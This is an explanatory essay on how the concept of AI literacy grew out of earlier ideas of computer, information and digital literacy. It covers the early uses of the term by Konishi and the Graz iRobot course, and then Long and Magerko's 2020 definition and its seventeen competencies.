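# AI literacy and digital literacy: where the concept came from and how it is defined

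## Literacy, digital literacy, and how such abilities are measured

AI literacy is what people who are not AI specialists should know about artificial intelligence and be able to do with it. There is little agreement beyond that. In *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education*, Gu and Ericson (2025) reviewed 124 studies and found the term used both for lessons where kindergarten children interact with social robots and for exercises where computer science undergraduates practise writing instructions for a chatbot.

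Part of the trouble is that the meaning of "AI" has changed. Gu and Ericson recount that it meant search algorithms in the 1950s, expert systems (programs that reason from a specialist's rules) in the 1980s, machine learning (programs that pick up patterns from data) in the 2000s, and large language models, which produce text, by the early 2020s. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages.

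Much of the argument over AI literacy repeats earlier disputes about older kinds of literacy. Many writers explain AI literacy in terms of digital literacy, which is the ability to find, evaluate, make and share information with digital devices, including the judgement and conduct this requires.

### How a word for reading came to cover computers

Literacy first meant reading and writing, but people now use the word for other abilities too. Collins and Blot, in *Literacy and Literacies*, mention "computer literacy", "moral literacy" and "emotional literacy". Nearly everyone thinks every adult should be able to read, so calling a technical skill a "literacy" implies that everyone needs it, not just specialists.

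In the 1980s, the usual term was "computer literacy." According to David Bawden's historical chapter in Lankshear and Knobel's *Digital Literacies* (2008), it mostly meant being able to operate common software. Lankshear and Knobel describe a commercial exam, IC³, that tests skills of this kind. Candidates pick the output devices from a list of hardware, choose the number of bytes in a megabyte, and exit Word without using the close box.

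Information literacy gained ground in the 1990s, largely through academic librarians. The American Library Association had set out a six-step version in 1989: recognising a need for information, identifying what is needed, then finding, evaluating, organising and using it. The software drills had not taught evaluation. Bawden criticises the steps as formulaic and says they assume a person who starts with a clearly stated need. That suits a pupil writing an essay on the Suez crisis better than someone looking at whatever appears on a screen. Other lists were much broader. In 1996 Shapiro and Hughes proposed a kind of computer literacy with seven components, several of which read much like current goals for AI literacy: understanding how society produces information, understanding new developments in technology, and evaluating whether a new technology is of any benefit.

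In the 1990s, "digital literacy" usually meant the ability to make sense of hypertext and multimedia. Paul Gilster's book *Digital Literacy* (1997) gave the phrase its present sense. He defined it as the ability to understand and use information presented by computer in many formats and from many sources, and summed it up as "mastering ideas, not keystrokes". At one point he named four core competencies: searching the internet, navigating hypertext, assembling knowledge from different sources, and evaluating content. He was inconsistent about which mattered most, and reviewers found the book disorganised.

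Bawden thinks the looseness of Gilster's definition helped. What Gilster wrote with mailing lists and early search engines in mind still made sense for blogs and social networks ten years later. Lankshear and Knobel distinguish definitions that state an idea from those that turn it into a list of tasks to perform. A general idea stays relevant as technology changes, but nobody can mark an exam on it. The megabyte question is easy to mark but has little to do with why anyone wanted digital literacy. Definitions of AI literacy involve the same trade-off, and AI is changing faster than the technologies Gilster wrote about.

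*Digital Literacy* (Eshet-Alkalai, 2004), an early study from Israel, divided digital literacy into five literacies and gave people tasks for each. Photo-visual literacy is reading icons and graphic displays. Reproduction literacy is making something new and meaningful out of existing pieces, which raises the question of plagiarism. Branching literacy is moving through linked pages without getting lost, and information literacy is doubting what one finds there. Socio-emotional literacy, which Eshet-Alkalai considered the most complex, includes working out whether an online appeal for blood donors is a hoax.

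His participants were ten high-school students, ten university students and ten adults over thirty. The two younger groups did better at decoding graphic interfaces and at planning a trip to an unfamiliar country by browsing the web. The adults did better at giving new meaning to existing texts and at criticising how seven online news sources had reported events. With ten people in each group, the results only hint that "digital literacy" is several abilities, and that a person can have some without the others.

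A smaller pilot in the same article involved three first-graders from Chile and Israel who had never studied English. They spent hours a day with animated storybooks that highlighted each English word as a voice read it. When tested, they identified between 53% and 79% of single words shown out of context, but only between 3% and 9% of single letters. They had learned the words as pictures. Whether they were reading depends on whether reading requires understanding how written words work or only recognising them. A similar question arises in AI literacy, where people disagree about whether a chatbot user must know how the chatbot works.

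### Wan Ng's three dimensions

Wan Ng's *Can we teach digital natives digital literacy?* (2012) presents a simpler model, which writers on AI literacy still borrow. Its three dimensions overlap, and full digital literacy includes all of them.

The technical dimension is the ability to operate digital tools. For example, a student whose lecture video keeps freezing works out that the connection is slow and lowers the picture quality. The cognitive dimension is the ability to think critically while searching for, judging and creating digital material. A student who finds two websites that disagree about a medicine uses it to work out which deserves more trust. In Memarian and Doleck's explanation of the model, in *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy*, this dimension also includes knowledge of copyright and plagiarism. The social-emotional dimension is behaving responsibly and protecting oneself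 online. A student with this ability doesn't post a home address in a group chat and, if the chat turns threatening, recognises the threat, blocks the sender and reports it.

Ng's title refers to "digital natives", Marc Prensky's term for a generation that grew up with technology and supposedly has a natural gift for it. Research has tended not to support the idea, but it has persisted elsewhere. This April, Peters (2026), in *Digitally Native or Digitally Naïve?*, told teachers about a new report disputing it. Ng studied undergraduates on an e-learning course at an Australian university. They picked up unfamiliar tools easily and made useful things with them, though they needed to learn which technologies counted as educational. Ng concluded that such students can be taught digital literacy, but based this on the students' perceptions of their own ability, which are weaker evidence than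 observations of them using it.

Smith and Storrs (2023), in *Digital literacies, social media, and undergraduate learning*, kept the technical and cognitive dimensions of Ng's model but replaced the social-emotional one with a "sociocultural" dimension to account for unequal access, power, and the ways a society shapes its technologies. Ng's dimension concerns how a person behaves online, while theirs also covers where the technology came from and whose circumstances it reflects.

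### What a literacy is for

In 1984 the psychologist Sylvia Scribner described three metaphors that people use for literacy, which Gu and Ericson take as a starting point for sorting the AI studies. Literacy as adaptation is what a person needs to get by, such as reading well enough to complete a job application. Literacy as power lets a group act for itself, as when tenants learn to read their leases and then organise against the landlord. Literacy as a state of grace is the notion that reading makes someone a better, wiser or more respectable person. Scribner's ideal combined all three, and *Post 2*, a student's notes on her essay by Struble, quotes her description of it as "simultaneously adaptive, socially empowering, and self-enhancing".

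In *The Literacy Myth*, Harvey Graff and John Duffy use the term "literacy myth" for the belief that literacy is necessary for economic development, democracy, sharper minds and social mobility, and always leads to them. They point out that many attempts to measure such effects have failed. This is a reason for caution about promises that AI literacy will bring jobs and healthy democracies.

Stuart Selber similarly divided computer literacy into functional, critical and rhetorical literacy. With a social media feed, functional literacy is being able to post, search and change the settings. Critical literacy is asking why the feed shows these items and who earns money from that. Rhetorical literacy draws on both to express something through the feed, such as a short video that turns the neighbours against a new road. Gu and Ericson match functional literacy with Scribner's "adaptation" and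 critical literacy with her "power". Her "state of grace" has no real equivalent in Selber, so they keep it but rename it "indirectly beneficial".

These distinctions matter because people who call for "AI literacy" in schools can want different things, such as employees who work faster with the tools or citizens who can object to them. Something similar had already happened with digital literacy. In *The five resources of critical digital literacy*, Hinrichsen and Coombs (2014) complained that universities had framed the subject in an "overly technocratic and acritical" way, and they drew on older work on critical reading to address this.

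### Four possible relations between AI literacy and digital literacy

Researchers disagreed about which literacies include which others well before AI entered the discussion. UNESCO's 2018 definition, as quoted on a University of Hong Kong teaching page, includes computer, information and media literacy in digital literacy. *Tools for assessing teacher digital literacy*, a review of instruments, describes researchers who do the same, others who treat digital literacy as part of media and information literacy, and others who treat all of these as part of competency with information and communication technology. Bawden was unsure whether computer literacy is part of digital literacy or a prerequisite for it.

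AI literacy could be a subset of digital literacy, require it as a prerequisite, extend it, or be separate from it. The effects of choosing one definition over another are easiest to see in a school that already teaches digital literacy. Singapore's Ministry of Education lists nine digital competencies for its schools, including online safety, responsible conduct, managing information, computational thinking and keeping up to date with technology.

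If AI literacy is a subset of digital literacy, such a school has little to reorganise and needs no new subject or exam. Checking a chatbot's answer goes under managing information, and the item about keeping up to date is meant to cover new developments like this. But topics without an obvious place, such as how a system learns from data, may get half a lesson or none.

If digital literacy is a prerequisite for AI literacy, pupils who can't yet search, save and check sources would learn to do so first and study AI in a later year. Generative AI has weakened the case for teaching technical skills first, because people can use it by typing in ordinary language. Gu and Ericson count this among the changes that opened AI up to far more people. A child who cannot manage folders can still ask a chatbot for an essay. The case for teaching judgement first is much stronger. A pupil who doesn't know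 how to check a claim on a web page, where there is at least an author to look up, will probably do worse with a chatbot's fluent paragraph, which has no author.

Memarian and Doleck treat AI literacy as an extension of digital literacy, keeping its categories and adding to them. Ng's social-emotional dimension, for instance, would now include what not to tell a chatbot. A school taking this view would keep its existing scheme, revise every heading and write some new material. Memarian and Doleck coded 72 studies of AI literacy against Ng's dimensions and looked for anything that did not fit. Their review is good evidence that much of the literature on AI literacy can be sorted under Ng's headings, but weaker evidence that AI literacy is an extension of digital literacy, since they assumed this before they started coding.

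AI literacy could instead be a separate ability that involves the same devices. In that case, the school's good record in digital literacy would not show that its pupils are AI literate, and a pupil with top marks for online research might be a beginner with AI. The school would need a separate AI assessment and separate AI lessons, perhaps taught by the mathematics or science staff.

Anyone can make AI literacy a subset of digital literacy by defining digital literacy widely enough. But researchers can test two of the other relations by measuring both abilities. If digital literacy is a prerequisite, pupils who are weak in it should rarely do well at AI literacy. If the two are separate, a pupil's score in one should not predict their score in the other well.

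### Questionnaires, tests and their statistics

Digital literacy is what psychologists call a construct, an ability or trait that they cannot observe directly and so infer from people's answers or behaviour. Researchers commonly measure it in two ways. A self-report scale is a questionnaire in which people rate their own ability, for example by choosing a number from 1 to 5 for "I can tell whether a website is trustworthy". A performance test sets tasks with right or wrong answers, such as asking pupils to pick out the advertisements disguised as news from ten web pages.

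Suppose five pupils do both.

| Pupil | Self-rating (1 to 5) | Test score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 |
| Chloe | 3 | 7 |
| Dev | 2 | 4 |
| Ema | 1 | 6 |

Ana is sure of herself but scores below Ema, who has no confidence at all. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 (the higher one score, the lower the other) through 0 (no straight-line connection) to 1 (they rise in perfect step). The average self-rating here is 3 and the average test score is 6. Multiplying each pupil's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average test score gives −2 for Ana (2 × −1), 2 for Ben (1 × 2), 0 for Chloe, 2 for Dev (−1 × −2) and 0 for Ema, a total of 2. The squared distances add up to 10 for the ratings and 10 for the test, and dividing 2 by the square root of 10 × 10 gives a correlation of 0.2. If a real study with hundreds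 of pupils got that figure, the questionnaire would be a poor substitute for the test. With five pupils it could easily be chance.

A factor is a group of questions whose answers rise and fall together, which researchers then treat as measuring one part of an ability. Factors come from the data and don't always match the parts researchers planned to measure. In *Social connectedness and digital literacy in later life*, researchers built a questionnaire for older adults in China, drawing partly on DigComp, the European Commission's framework of digital competence. They planned five areas: operational skills, information, communication, content creation and security. The answers also formed five factors, but different ones. Questions on basic operations, online ethics and security awareness formed a single factor, while questions on judging whether information is credible and questions on finding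 it belonged to separate factors. So when a model has three dimensions on paper, as Ng's does, people's answers may not divide the same way.

Reliability is how consistently the items of an instrument measure the same thing. The usual figure is Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum. For k questions,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single questions / variance of the total score)

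where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread. If the questions have nothing to do with one another, the total score spreads only as much as the separate questions added up, the fraction is 1 and alpha is 0. If everyone answers every question in the same way, the totals spread far more, the fraction shrinks to 1/k and alpha comes out at 1. The questionnaire for older adults had 47 statements and alphas between 0.755 and 0.890 for its five factors. The lowest belonged to judging information, which had only three statements. That is arguably the part of digital literacy that matters most for AI, and it got the thinnest measurement.

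A high alpha shows that answers to a set of questions are consistent, but it does not show what the questions measure. Smith and Storrs invited 2,500 Canadian undergraduates to a survey and got 496 usable responses, with alphas above 0.8 on the rating scales. The answers might be consistent because they reflect skill or because they reflect confidence, and the alpha would look the same in either case.

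Tests can give a less favourable picture. researchED's *Myth-busting* (2019) summarises work by McGrew and colleagues, who set tasks for students from middle school to college in twelve American states. Students at every level struggled to evaluate online claims and sources. Ng's Australian undergraduates appeared more capable, but they were a different group, and part of the evidence was self-assessment.

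The weakness of tests is that they tend to measure whatever is easy to mark. IC³ uses only questions with right or wrong answers, and so covers details such as the close box in Word. Eshet-Alkalai's task with the seven news sources is closer to what Gilster meant by ideas, but someone has to judge the quality of each person's criticism, and his results come from thirty people.

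## The first uses of "AI literacy", 2015 to 2016

The two texts usually cited as the earliest on AI literacy are a column by an economist in Tokyo and a two-page conference paper by three researchers in Graz, Austria, published within months of each other. Both use the phrase without crediting anyone for it, and to mean quite different abilities.

### Noticing what a machine could take over

Konishi (2016) wrote *What is Needed for AI Literacy?* for RIETI, a Japanese government-backed institute for economic policy, as part of a series on the economy's priorities for the coming year. The column is dated 25 December 2015 and went online on 13 January 2016, so citing either year is reasonable.

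According to Konishi, AI at the time excelled at categorisation, repetition, exploration, organisation and optimisation, but a person still had to set up the hypothesis, choose the algorithm and interpret the results. In one of Konishi's examples, researchers at Nomura Securities trained a system on a government survey to classify passages about the economy as positive or negative. They then ran the Bank of Japan's monthly reports through it and turned the results into an index. The system was right about 90% of the time and read around the clock, at what Konishi calls the level of an upper elementary school pupil.

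Konishi says that data mining calls for data literacy, and analysing big data by machine learning calls for statistical literacy. AI literacy is for people who do neither, since nobody expects the public to write a deep learning algorithm. For Konishi, it consists of noticing, ideally out of habit, whether a standardised task has not yet been handed to AI because there is too much data, and whether people are spending too much labour, money or time on the five kinds of work that AI does well.

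Suppose a shop owner spends every Monday sorting two hundred customer emails into orders, complaints and questions. An AI-literate owner would see that this is a large categorisation task that a machine might do. Konishi's own example is writing down your mother's recipe as digital text, because once cooking robots exist, the data might be the start of a business selling home-cooked meals. The column ends by advising readers to be ready to let go of tasks that AI can do and to invest in strengths that it can't match.

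The definition comes from an opinion column and isn't based on a study. It omits checking the machine's output, which nearly everyone now includes. Konishi does say that humans must assess the results, but only when discussing the people who set up the system, not as part of the literacy. A shop owner who never checks a new program, and so misses that it files half the complaints as spam, would still count as AI literate. The list of five tasks is long out of date (it doesn't include composing text), but the habit of asking what work a machine could do is as useful as ever.

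### Fourteen hours of automata and search

Burgsteiner, Kandlhofer and Steinbauer (2016) begin *IRobot* by complaining that people use Google, Siri and smartphones but hardly anybody knows the technology behind them. They expected literacy in "AI/computer science" to become a major issue, as classic literacy (reading, writing and mathematics) already is. They also hoped that it would prepare pupils for university and for careers in science and engineering. This hope fits poorly with the comparison to classic literacy, because everyone needs to read but few people need to be ready for an engineering degree.

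Their course, iRobot, ran in spring 2015 at an Austrian high school, where university researchers taught it in seven weekly two-hour units. The topics came from the standard university textbook on AI, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The course started with automata, which describe a machine as a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. A simple robot might have the states "driving" and "turning", and switch from one to the other when its bumper touches a wall. The pupils described their own robots this way. They went on to agents, meaning systems that sense their surroundings and choose actions, and built small Lego vehicles to go with the theory. Then they programmed a robot to explore a labyrinth and draw up the corresponding graph, a network of points and connections.

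Search took up more of the course than most topics. The pupils learned three ways to find a route through a graph. Breadth-first search looks at everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path to its end before backing up to try another. A* search (pronounced "A star") is cleverer, and gives each point a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the distance travelled so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. Suppose a robot has explored two corridors. It has gone 3 squares down the left one and is at least 8 squares from the exit there, for a score of 11. It has gone 5 squares down the right one and is at least 4 from the exit there, for a score of 9. A* continues on the right. If that corridor bends away and its score climbs past 11, the search goes back to the left one. Once the exit has the lowest score, the search has found the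 shortest route, as long as h never overestimates. The pupils worked through this on paper and then programmed it in C#.

A planning program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In the planning unit, pupils had to solve a problem of this kind as the program would, by matching symbols. To stop them from relying on common sense, the teachers scrambled the words, so that the goal "Have(Bananas)" became "Eahv(Nnaaabs)" and the pupils didn't know that bananas were involved. This exercise is probably the part of the course most useful to a non-specialist, because it lets a person experience how a system can reach a correct answer without understanding what the answer is about. The course ended with a presentation and discussion of different approaches to machine learning, including neural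 networks.

The evidence that the course worked is thin. Nine pupils took part, eight boys and one girl, with an average age of 16.5. All had volunteered and had experience with robotics. Burgsteiner and colleagues call the school representative, though robotics was part of its regular curriculum. After the course the pupils filled in a questionnaire assessing their own skills, and the researchers interviewed each of them and kept notes on the lessons. There was no test before or after the course, and no comparison group. The researchers write that the project succeeded in teaching the foundations of AI, but near the end of the paper they more carefully describe the pupils as "confident about the various topics", which is what a self-assessment can show. They also acknowledge that there were too few lessons, too few pupils and too much homework, and that pupils had come expecting different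 things.

The same year, the Graz researchers' *Artificial intelligence and computer science in education* (Kandlhofer, Steinbauer and colleagues, 2016) set out a much larger scheme for teaching AI from kindergarten to university. A later German-language article, *Digital Literacy* (Kandlhofer and Ehardt-Schmiederer, 2023), describes its modules for kindergarten, primary school, lower and upper secondary school, and the bachelor's degree for future computer science teachers. Each module covered core AI topics at its own level of difficulty and built on the ones before, as lessons in reading and writing do. Because the sequence begins with five-year-olds, the comparison with reading is more convincing than it was for iRobot alone, which taught A* to nine robotics enthusiasts and looks like an advanced elective.

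### One phrase for two abilities

A person can easily be AI literate in Konishi's sense without having the skills taught in the iRobot course, and vice versa. Konishi's shop owner would fail the course, and a pupil who can program A* may never have wondered which household chores a machine could do.

Gu and Ericson's categories help describe the difference. Besides defining three kinds of literacy, they sort studies by whether they treat AI as technical detail, as a tool, or as something with social and cultural effects. They adapted this from the Dagstuhl Triangle, a German scheme for teaching about digital systems. Their review starts too late to include either early text, but the Graz course treats AI as technical detail and Konishi's column treats it as a tool. The effects of AI on society hardly come up in either, beyond Konishi's thoughts on giving up some of one's work. Privacy appears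 only where Konishi summarises another researcher's talk on anonymising data so that companies and researchers can share it, and it is not part of the literacy. Neither text mentions bias or who profits from AI.

Later writers have nevertheless attributed such concerns to the early texts. Ranieri, Biagini and Cuomo (2026), in an article also called *From Digital Literacy to AI Literacy*, cite "Burgsteiner et al., 2016" for the worry that AI surveillance threatens privacy and civil liberties. The *IRobot* paper in the AAAI proceedings does not mention surveillance, and its only remark on confidentiality is about the pupils' questionnaires. Readers who know the early texts only through later citations may well be misled about their content.

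The Graz syllabus also dated quickly. Its banana exercise belongs to one of the older branches of AI, such as representing knowledge in logical form and reasoning from it. Gu and Ericson found that these branches almost never appear in the studies they reviewed, which date from 2020 to 2024 except for one from 2019.

### Did anyone use the phrase earlier?

In *Artificial Intelligence Literacy Research Field*, Tenório, Olari and colleagues (2023) analysed "AI literacy-related" publications from 1989 to 2021. That label can cover any course about AI, including one whose teachers never thought of it as a literacy, so the 1989 start date does not show that AI literacy is that old.

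There was plenty of such teaching. Burgsteiner and colleagues mention a 1996 high-school project on AI in robotics by Fok and Ong, a 2005 course for teachers by Dilger, and a 2010 report by Heinze, Haase and Higgins on several years of teaching AI to primary school children. They describe the school projects as covering selected topics, such as the history of AI, chatbots, neural networks and the Turing test (whether a person in conversation can tell a machine from a human). None of the three titles contains the word "literacy". The 1989 date most likely marks early research on teaching AI, with the name applied later. There is no sign that those early works used the phrase, though nobody seems to have checked them all.

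The best search for the phrase "AI literacy" is by Torabi and Erfanmanesh (2025), in *Mapping the thematic evolution of AI literacy research*. They searched the titles and keywords of works in Scopus, a large database of academic publications. Of the 881 works they ended up with, the earliest dates from 2016 and is the only one before 2019. So researchers were not using "AI literacy" as a label for their work before 2016, at least not in publications that Scopus covers.

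It is harder to say whether anyone had written the words before. Burgsteiner and colleagues use "AI literacy" only twice, both times in the body of the paper. The term isn't in their title or among their keywords, which are "Artificial Intelligence", "Computer Science Education" and "Teaching AI". A search of titles and keywords would therefore miss the paper often credited with the term, and it could miss an older one in the same way. Torabi and Erfanmanesh don't name the single work from 2016 that they include. They class it as half computer science and half engineering, which would fit Kandlhofer and colleagues' paper from an engineering education conference, but this is a guess.

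Shoustikova, Zaripova and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the scope of artificial intelligence literacy in education*, state that the concept was first used in the iRobot paper and that the first article on the subject dates from 2019. Both can be true because their count excluded conference papers, including the iRobot paper. They don't mention Konishi, whose column is not an academic publication and would not turn up in the databases they searched.

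Konishi's use of the phrase was published about a month before the Austrians'. But their paper is in the proceedings of a 2016 conference and was probably written in 2015, so they may have written the phrase first. The order hardly matters, because "computer literacy", "data literacy" and "statistical literacy" were already in use, and anyone could have put "AI" in front of "literacy". Konishi introduces the phrase casually, with "What about AI literacy?", and the Austrians put it in quotation marks the second time they use it.

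### How digital literacy came into the story

A common account is that AI literacy began as a subset of digital literacy, or at least grew out of it. The education writer Stephen Downes calls it an "offshoot of digital literacy" that had been "bubbling up through the discourse" for a few years. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) describes it as evolving from digital literacy, data literacy and computational thinking, citing a 2024 article.

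The texts of 2015 and 2016 don't support this. Neither Konishi's column nor the iRobot paper mentions digital literacy. Konishi relates AI literacy to data literacy and statistical literacy but doesn't make it part of either, since it is meant for people who need neither for their work. Burgsteiner and colleagues compare AI literacy to reading, writing and mathematics, and place AI within computer science. The iRobot course could count as part of digital literacy if the term were stretched to cover all of computer science, but Gilster was writing about judging and using information, which has little to do with A*.

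TU Graz, the Austrian university where Kandlhofer and Steinbauer worked, lists the kindergarten-to-university paper under an educational robotics project that ran from September 2014 to August 2017. Another paper on the high-school class, *iRobot: Teaching an Evaluated, Competencies-Based Introductory Artificial Intelligence Class in Highschools* (2016), came out of the same project. Ranieri and colleagues cite Kandlhofer's 2016 paper for its comparison of AI literacy with reading and writing, although they argue that AI literacy builds on digital literacy and goes beyond it.

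Seven years later, one of the Austrians did connect AI literacy to digital literacy. In their 2023 article, Kandlhofer and Ehardt-Schmiederer ask how schools can achieve digital literacy from an early age, and the first model project they describe is the 2016 AI literacy scheme. They reason that AI, big data, automation and robotics all rest on basic ideas from computer science, and that computational thinking (breaking a problem into parts and working out steps to solve it) is the foundation of digital competence. This comes close to making AI literacy a part of digital literacy. But the article dates from 2023, when many others were already writing about the two together, so it can't show what the group thought in 2016.

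Memarian and Doleck assume that AI literacy extends digital literacy, but they also observe that researchers rarely connect the two. If the term had originated in work on digital literacy, researchers would probably make the connection often.

A change in who was doing the research may explain how AI literacy came to be seen as an extension of digital literacy. In Torabi and Erfanmanesh's figures, the only 2016 publication is classed entirely under computer science and engineering. From 2019 to 2021, the social sciences, which include education, account for 68.6% of publications and computer science for 12.1%. By 2024 and 2025, computer science is down to 4.3%. The shares within a period add up to more than 100%, so they are only a rough guide to the direction of change. Education researchers already had models and questionnaires for digital literacy, so it was natural for them to treat AI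 as the next part of it.

It is not known who first called AI literacy a subset of digital literacy. The earliest easily dated explicit statement of how the two are related is from 2020. In it, Long and Magerko, whose definition of AI literacy became the most cited, described digital literacy as a prerequisite for AI literacy, which is a different claim from calling AI literacy a subset.

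## Long and Magerko's definition of 2020 and its seventeen competencies

Long and Magerko, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented their definition of AI literacy in *What is AI Literacy?*, a 2020 paper for a conference on human-computer interaction. They worried that people encounter AI without noticing it, for instance in a news feed, and that mistaken beliefs about it lead to misdirected regulation and to disappointment when the technology falls short.

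### Three abilities in one sentence

Long and Magerko define AI literacy as "a set of competencies" that should allow people to evaluate AI critically, to communicate with it and collaborate with it well, and to use it as a tool at work, at home and on the internet.

A job applicant who learns that a program screened her application and asks what past decisions it was trained on is evaluating AI critically. Someone who rephrases a request that a voice assistant misunderstood is communicating with AI, and a tourist who points a translation app at a menu is using AI as a tool. The last two abilities overlap, and Long and Magerko don't discuss where using AI as a tool ends and collaborating with it begins.

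This definition is far broader than the texts of 2015 and 2016. Konishi's shop owner, who sees that a machine could sort the customer emails, has part of the third ability, using AI as a tool, but may entirely lack the first, evaluating AI critically. The Graz pupils learned a good deal about how AI works. The definition doesn't mention this knowledge, though about half of the seventeen competencies cover it.

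On a strict reading of the definition, AI literacy is the set of competencies, and the three abilities are what those competencies make possible. The definition therefore implies that people with the competencies will evaluate AI, work with it and use it better than people without them. Long and Magerko did not test this. Guidry, who summarised the most cited work on AI literacy with universities in mind, points out that they also do not address how to assess the ability.

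### From 150 documents to a list

Long and Magerko searched the literature to find out what AI experts think people without a technical background should know about AI, and what those people already believe about it, rightly or wrongly. There was little research on teaching AI to non-specialists, so they carried out a scoping study. Unlike a systematic review, which fixes its search terms and inclusion rules beforehand, a scoping study lets both change along the way and includes work of any design, in order to map a field quickly.

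Long reviewed the 150 documents and consulted Magerko. The first search, for work on teaching AI, found 40 of them: 18 papers and 8 projects for learners without a technical background, and 14 papers on computer science undergraduates. The other 110 were 23 papers on how people perceive AI, 22 on AI ethics, 14 university syllabi, 13 papers on computer science education, 10 classic texts of AI research, 10 papers on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their results), 9 opinion polls, 6 papers on other literacies and 3 textbooks. Only about one document in six dealt with teaching AI to people without a technical background, whom the definition is about. Forty-four documents were grey literature, which has not gone through peer review.

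Long wrote down the key ideas, grouped similar ones, and asked whether each reflected the paper's definition of AI literacy, had the support of numerous sources, and would be useful to designers and educators.

The first question excluded ideas that didn't fit the definition, so the list can't serve as independent evidence for it. The second question has no threshold. Ten references support the competency of recognising AI, while the one about the human role in AI has two, a book by Meredith Broussard and a study of misconceptions among students in introductory machine learning courses. The third is a matter of judgement, and another reader of the same 150 documents might well have ended up with twelve competencies or twenty-five.

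That is normal for an exploratory paper, and Long and Magerko describe their method openly. Some later writers have made the list sound firmer than it is. *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum* (2025), for example, attributes the competencies to Delphi studies, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds, but Long and Magerko did not use a panel. Guidry's appendix words the competencies correctly but wrongly lists the machine learning ones under how people should use AI, and the one about sensors under how people perceive it.

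### Five questions, seventeen competencies

Long and Magerko sorted the competencies under five questions.

| Question | Competencies |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | Recognising AI; understanding intelligence; interdisciplinarity; general vs. narrow AI |
| What can AI do? | AI's strengths and weaknesses; imagining future AI |
| How does AI work? | Representations; decision-making; machine learning steps; human role in AI; data literacy; learning from data; critically interpreting data; action and reaction; sensors |
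| How should AI be used? | Ethics |
| How do people perceive AI? | Programmability |

Recognising AI means telling devices and programs that use AI from those that don't. This is hard because many people equate AI with robots, and others think only human-level intelligence counts as AI. For example, an app that learns from past traffic to predict your arrival time uses AI, but a thermostat that switches the heating on at 18 degrees does not.

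The competency "understanding intelligence" is the ability to discuss what intelligence means. Long and Magerko contrast two AI researchers, Roger Schank and Rodney Brooks. Schank listed traits such as communication, creativity and knowledge of the world, and thought the ability to learn mattered most. Brooks wanted to start with machines that have something like the intelligence of an insect and can cope with a real environment. Someone with this competency could discuss whether a robot vacuum cleaner is more intelligent than a chess program. On Brooks's view it arguably is, because it has to get around furniture and pets. Interdisciplinarity is knowing that there are several ways to build intelligent machines, and the last competency in this group is distinguishing AI that works in one domain from AI that rivals people across many.

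Under the second question, people should know which problems suit AI and use that knowledge to decide whether to give a task to a machine or a person. They should also be able to imagine future AI, which they can practise through an established exercise called design fiction. For example, a class might invent a fridge that orders food by itself, then work out what would happen to a family that is short of money that month and who else would know what the family eats.

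The nine competencies on how AI works follow a division of the field into cognitive systems, machine learning and robotics. The two most abstract, representations and decision-making, come from cognitive systems, which imitate theories of the human mind. A representation is a model of part of the world that a computer can process, and it always leaves something out. For example, if a school's software uses only grades and days absent to predict which pupils will drop out, it can't distinguish a girl who misses Mondays to care for her father from a girl with the same grades who misses them because she is bored. Decision-making is a general understanding of how a computer gets from a representation to a result. A person who has it knows that the software compares a pupil with past pupils, but doesn't need to know the formulas.

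A class building a program that names birds in photographs can illustrate the five machine learning competencies. The steps are to gather and prepare the pictures, choose a type of model, train it, test it and use it for predictions. People make choices at several points, such as which birds to include, and this is the human role. The program learns from the pictures, so a pupil who uploads her own photos is supplying training data. If every picture of a gull has the sea behind it, the program may call any bird on a beach a gull, and a pupil who looks for such flaws is interpreting data critically. Data literacy, the fifth, covers the general skills of reading and questioning data.

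The competencies drawn from robotics cover sensors and the fact that some AI systems act physically on the world. A robot may walk along a path it planned, or react to an obstacle by jumping back.

Ethics is a single competency that covers nine issues: privacy, employment, misinformation, the singularity (the moment when machines overtake human intelligence), ethical decision-making, diversity among the people who build AI, bias, transparency and accountability. One of Long and Magerko's examples is a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car drives at 125 miles an hour, which follows the instruction but isn't what the passenger intended.

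The fifth question has only one competency, knowing that people can program these systems. It comes from research in which children first treated a device as a person and only later realised that it was programmable. The rest of that part is advice for teachers and designers, including twelve of the paper's fifteen "design considerations". It describes the Eliza effect, in which a system uses simple techniques but looks complex, and people credit it with far more intelligence than it has. Long and Magerko also report that people tend to see more intelligence in a machine that explains a recommendation by saying you would enjoy it than in one that cites a percentage of similarity. Users ought to know this, but the paper lists encouraging people to question a system's intelligence and trustworthiness as a design consideration rather than a competency. Yet this is the closest the paper comes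 to the critical evaluation that its definition puts first.

There are other gaps between the definition and the list. Nine of the seventeen competencies are about how AI works, and none is about communicating with it. Only the one on strengths and weaknesses involves deciding whether to use AI. Nearly all the others involve recognising, understanding or describing something. Long and Magerko collected topics from university syllabi and school initiatives, then removed the mathematics. Most of these sources taught how AI works, which probably explains the gaps.

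### Which literacies come first

Long and Magerko make digital literacy a prerequisite for AI literacy because people need to know how to use computers to make sense of AI. Citing Bawden's chapter, they define digital literacy as the competencies a person needs to use computational devices. This definition is closer to what Bawden calls computer literacy than to Gilster's "mastering ideas, not keystrokes".

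If digital literacy means only knowing how to use a computer, the claim that it should come before AI literacy was already shaky. Long and Magerko discuss studies of young children talking to Siri and to a talking doll, which small children can do without knowing how to use a computer. The younger ones often thought the devices were smarter than themselves, so they had hardly made sense of AI, but lessons in opening files and saving documents would not have corrected them. The claim is more plausible if digital literacy also includes judging information. Long and Magerko don't argue for that, and they cite no study that measured both abilities in the same people.

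Long and Magerko are more convincing on programming. They argue that knowing how to program can help a person understand AI, but that it is a major barrier for beginners and most people who encounter AI in daily life will never need it. By that reasoning, the Graz course would drop its C# exercises. The argument has held up well, since people now direct AI systems in ordinary language.

Scientific literacy can also help, particularly with machine learning, but it isn't required. Data literacy overlaps with AI literacy. Long and Magerko include it as one of the seventeen competencies and refer readers to a list by Prado and Marzal for its content, so this one competency covers most of data literacy.

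### The five big ideas of AI4K12

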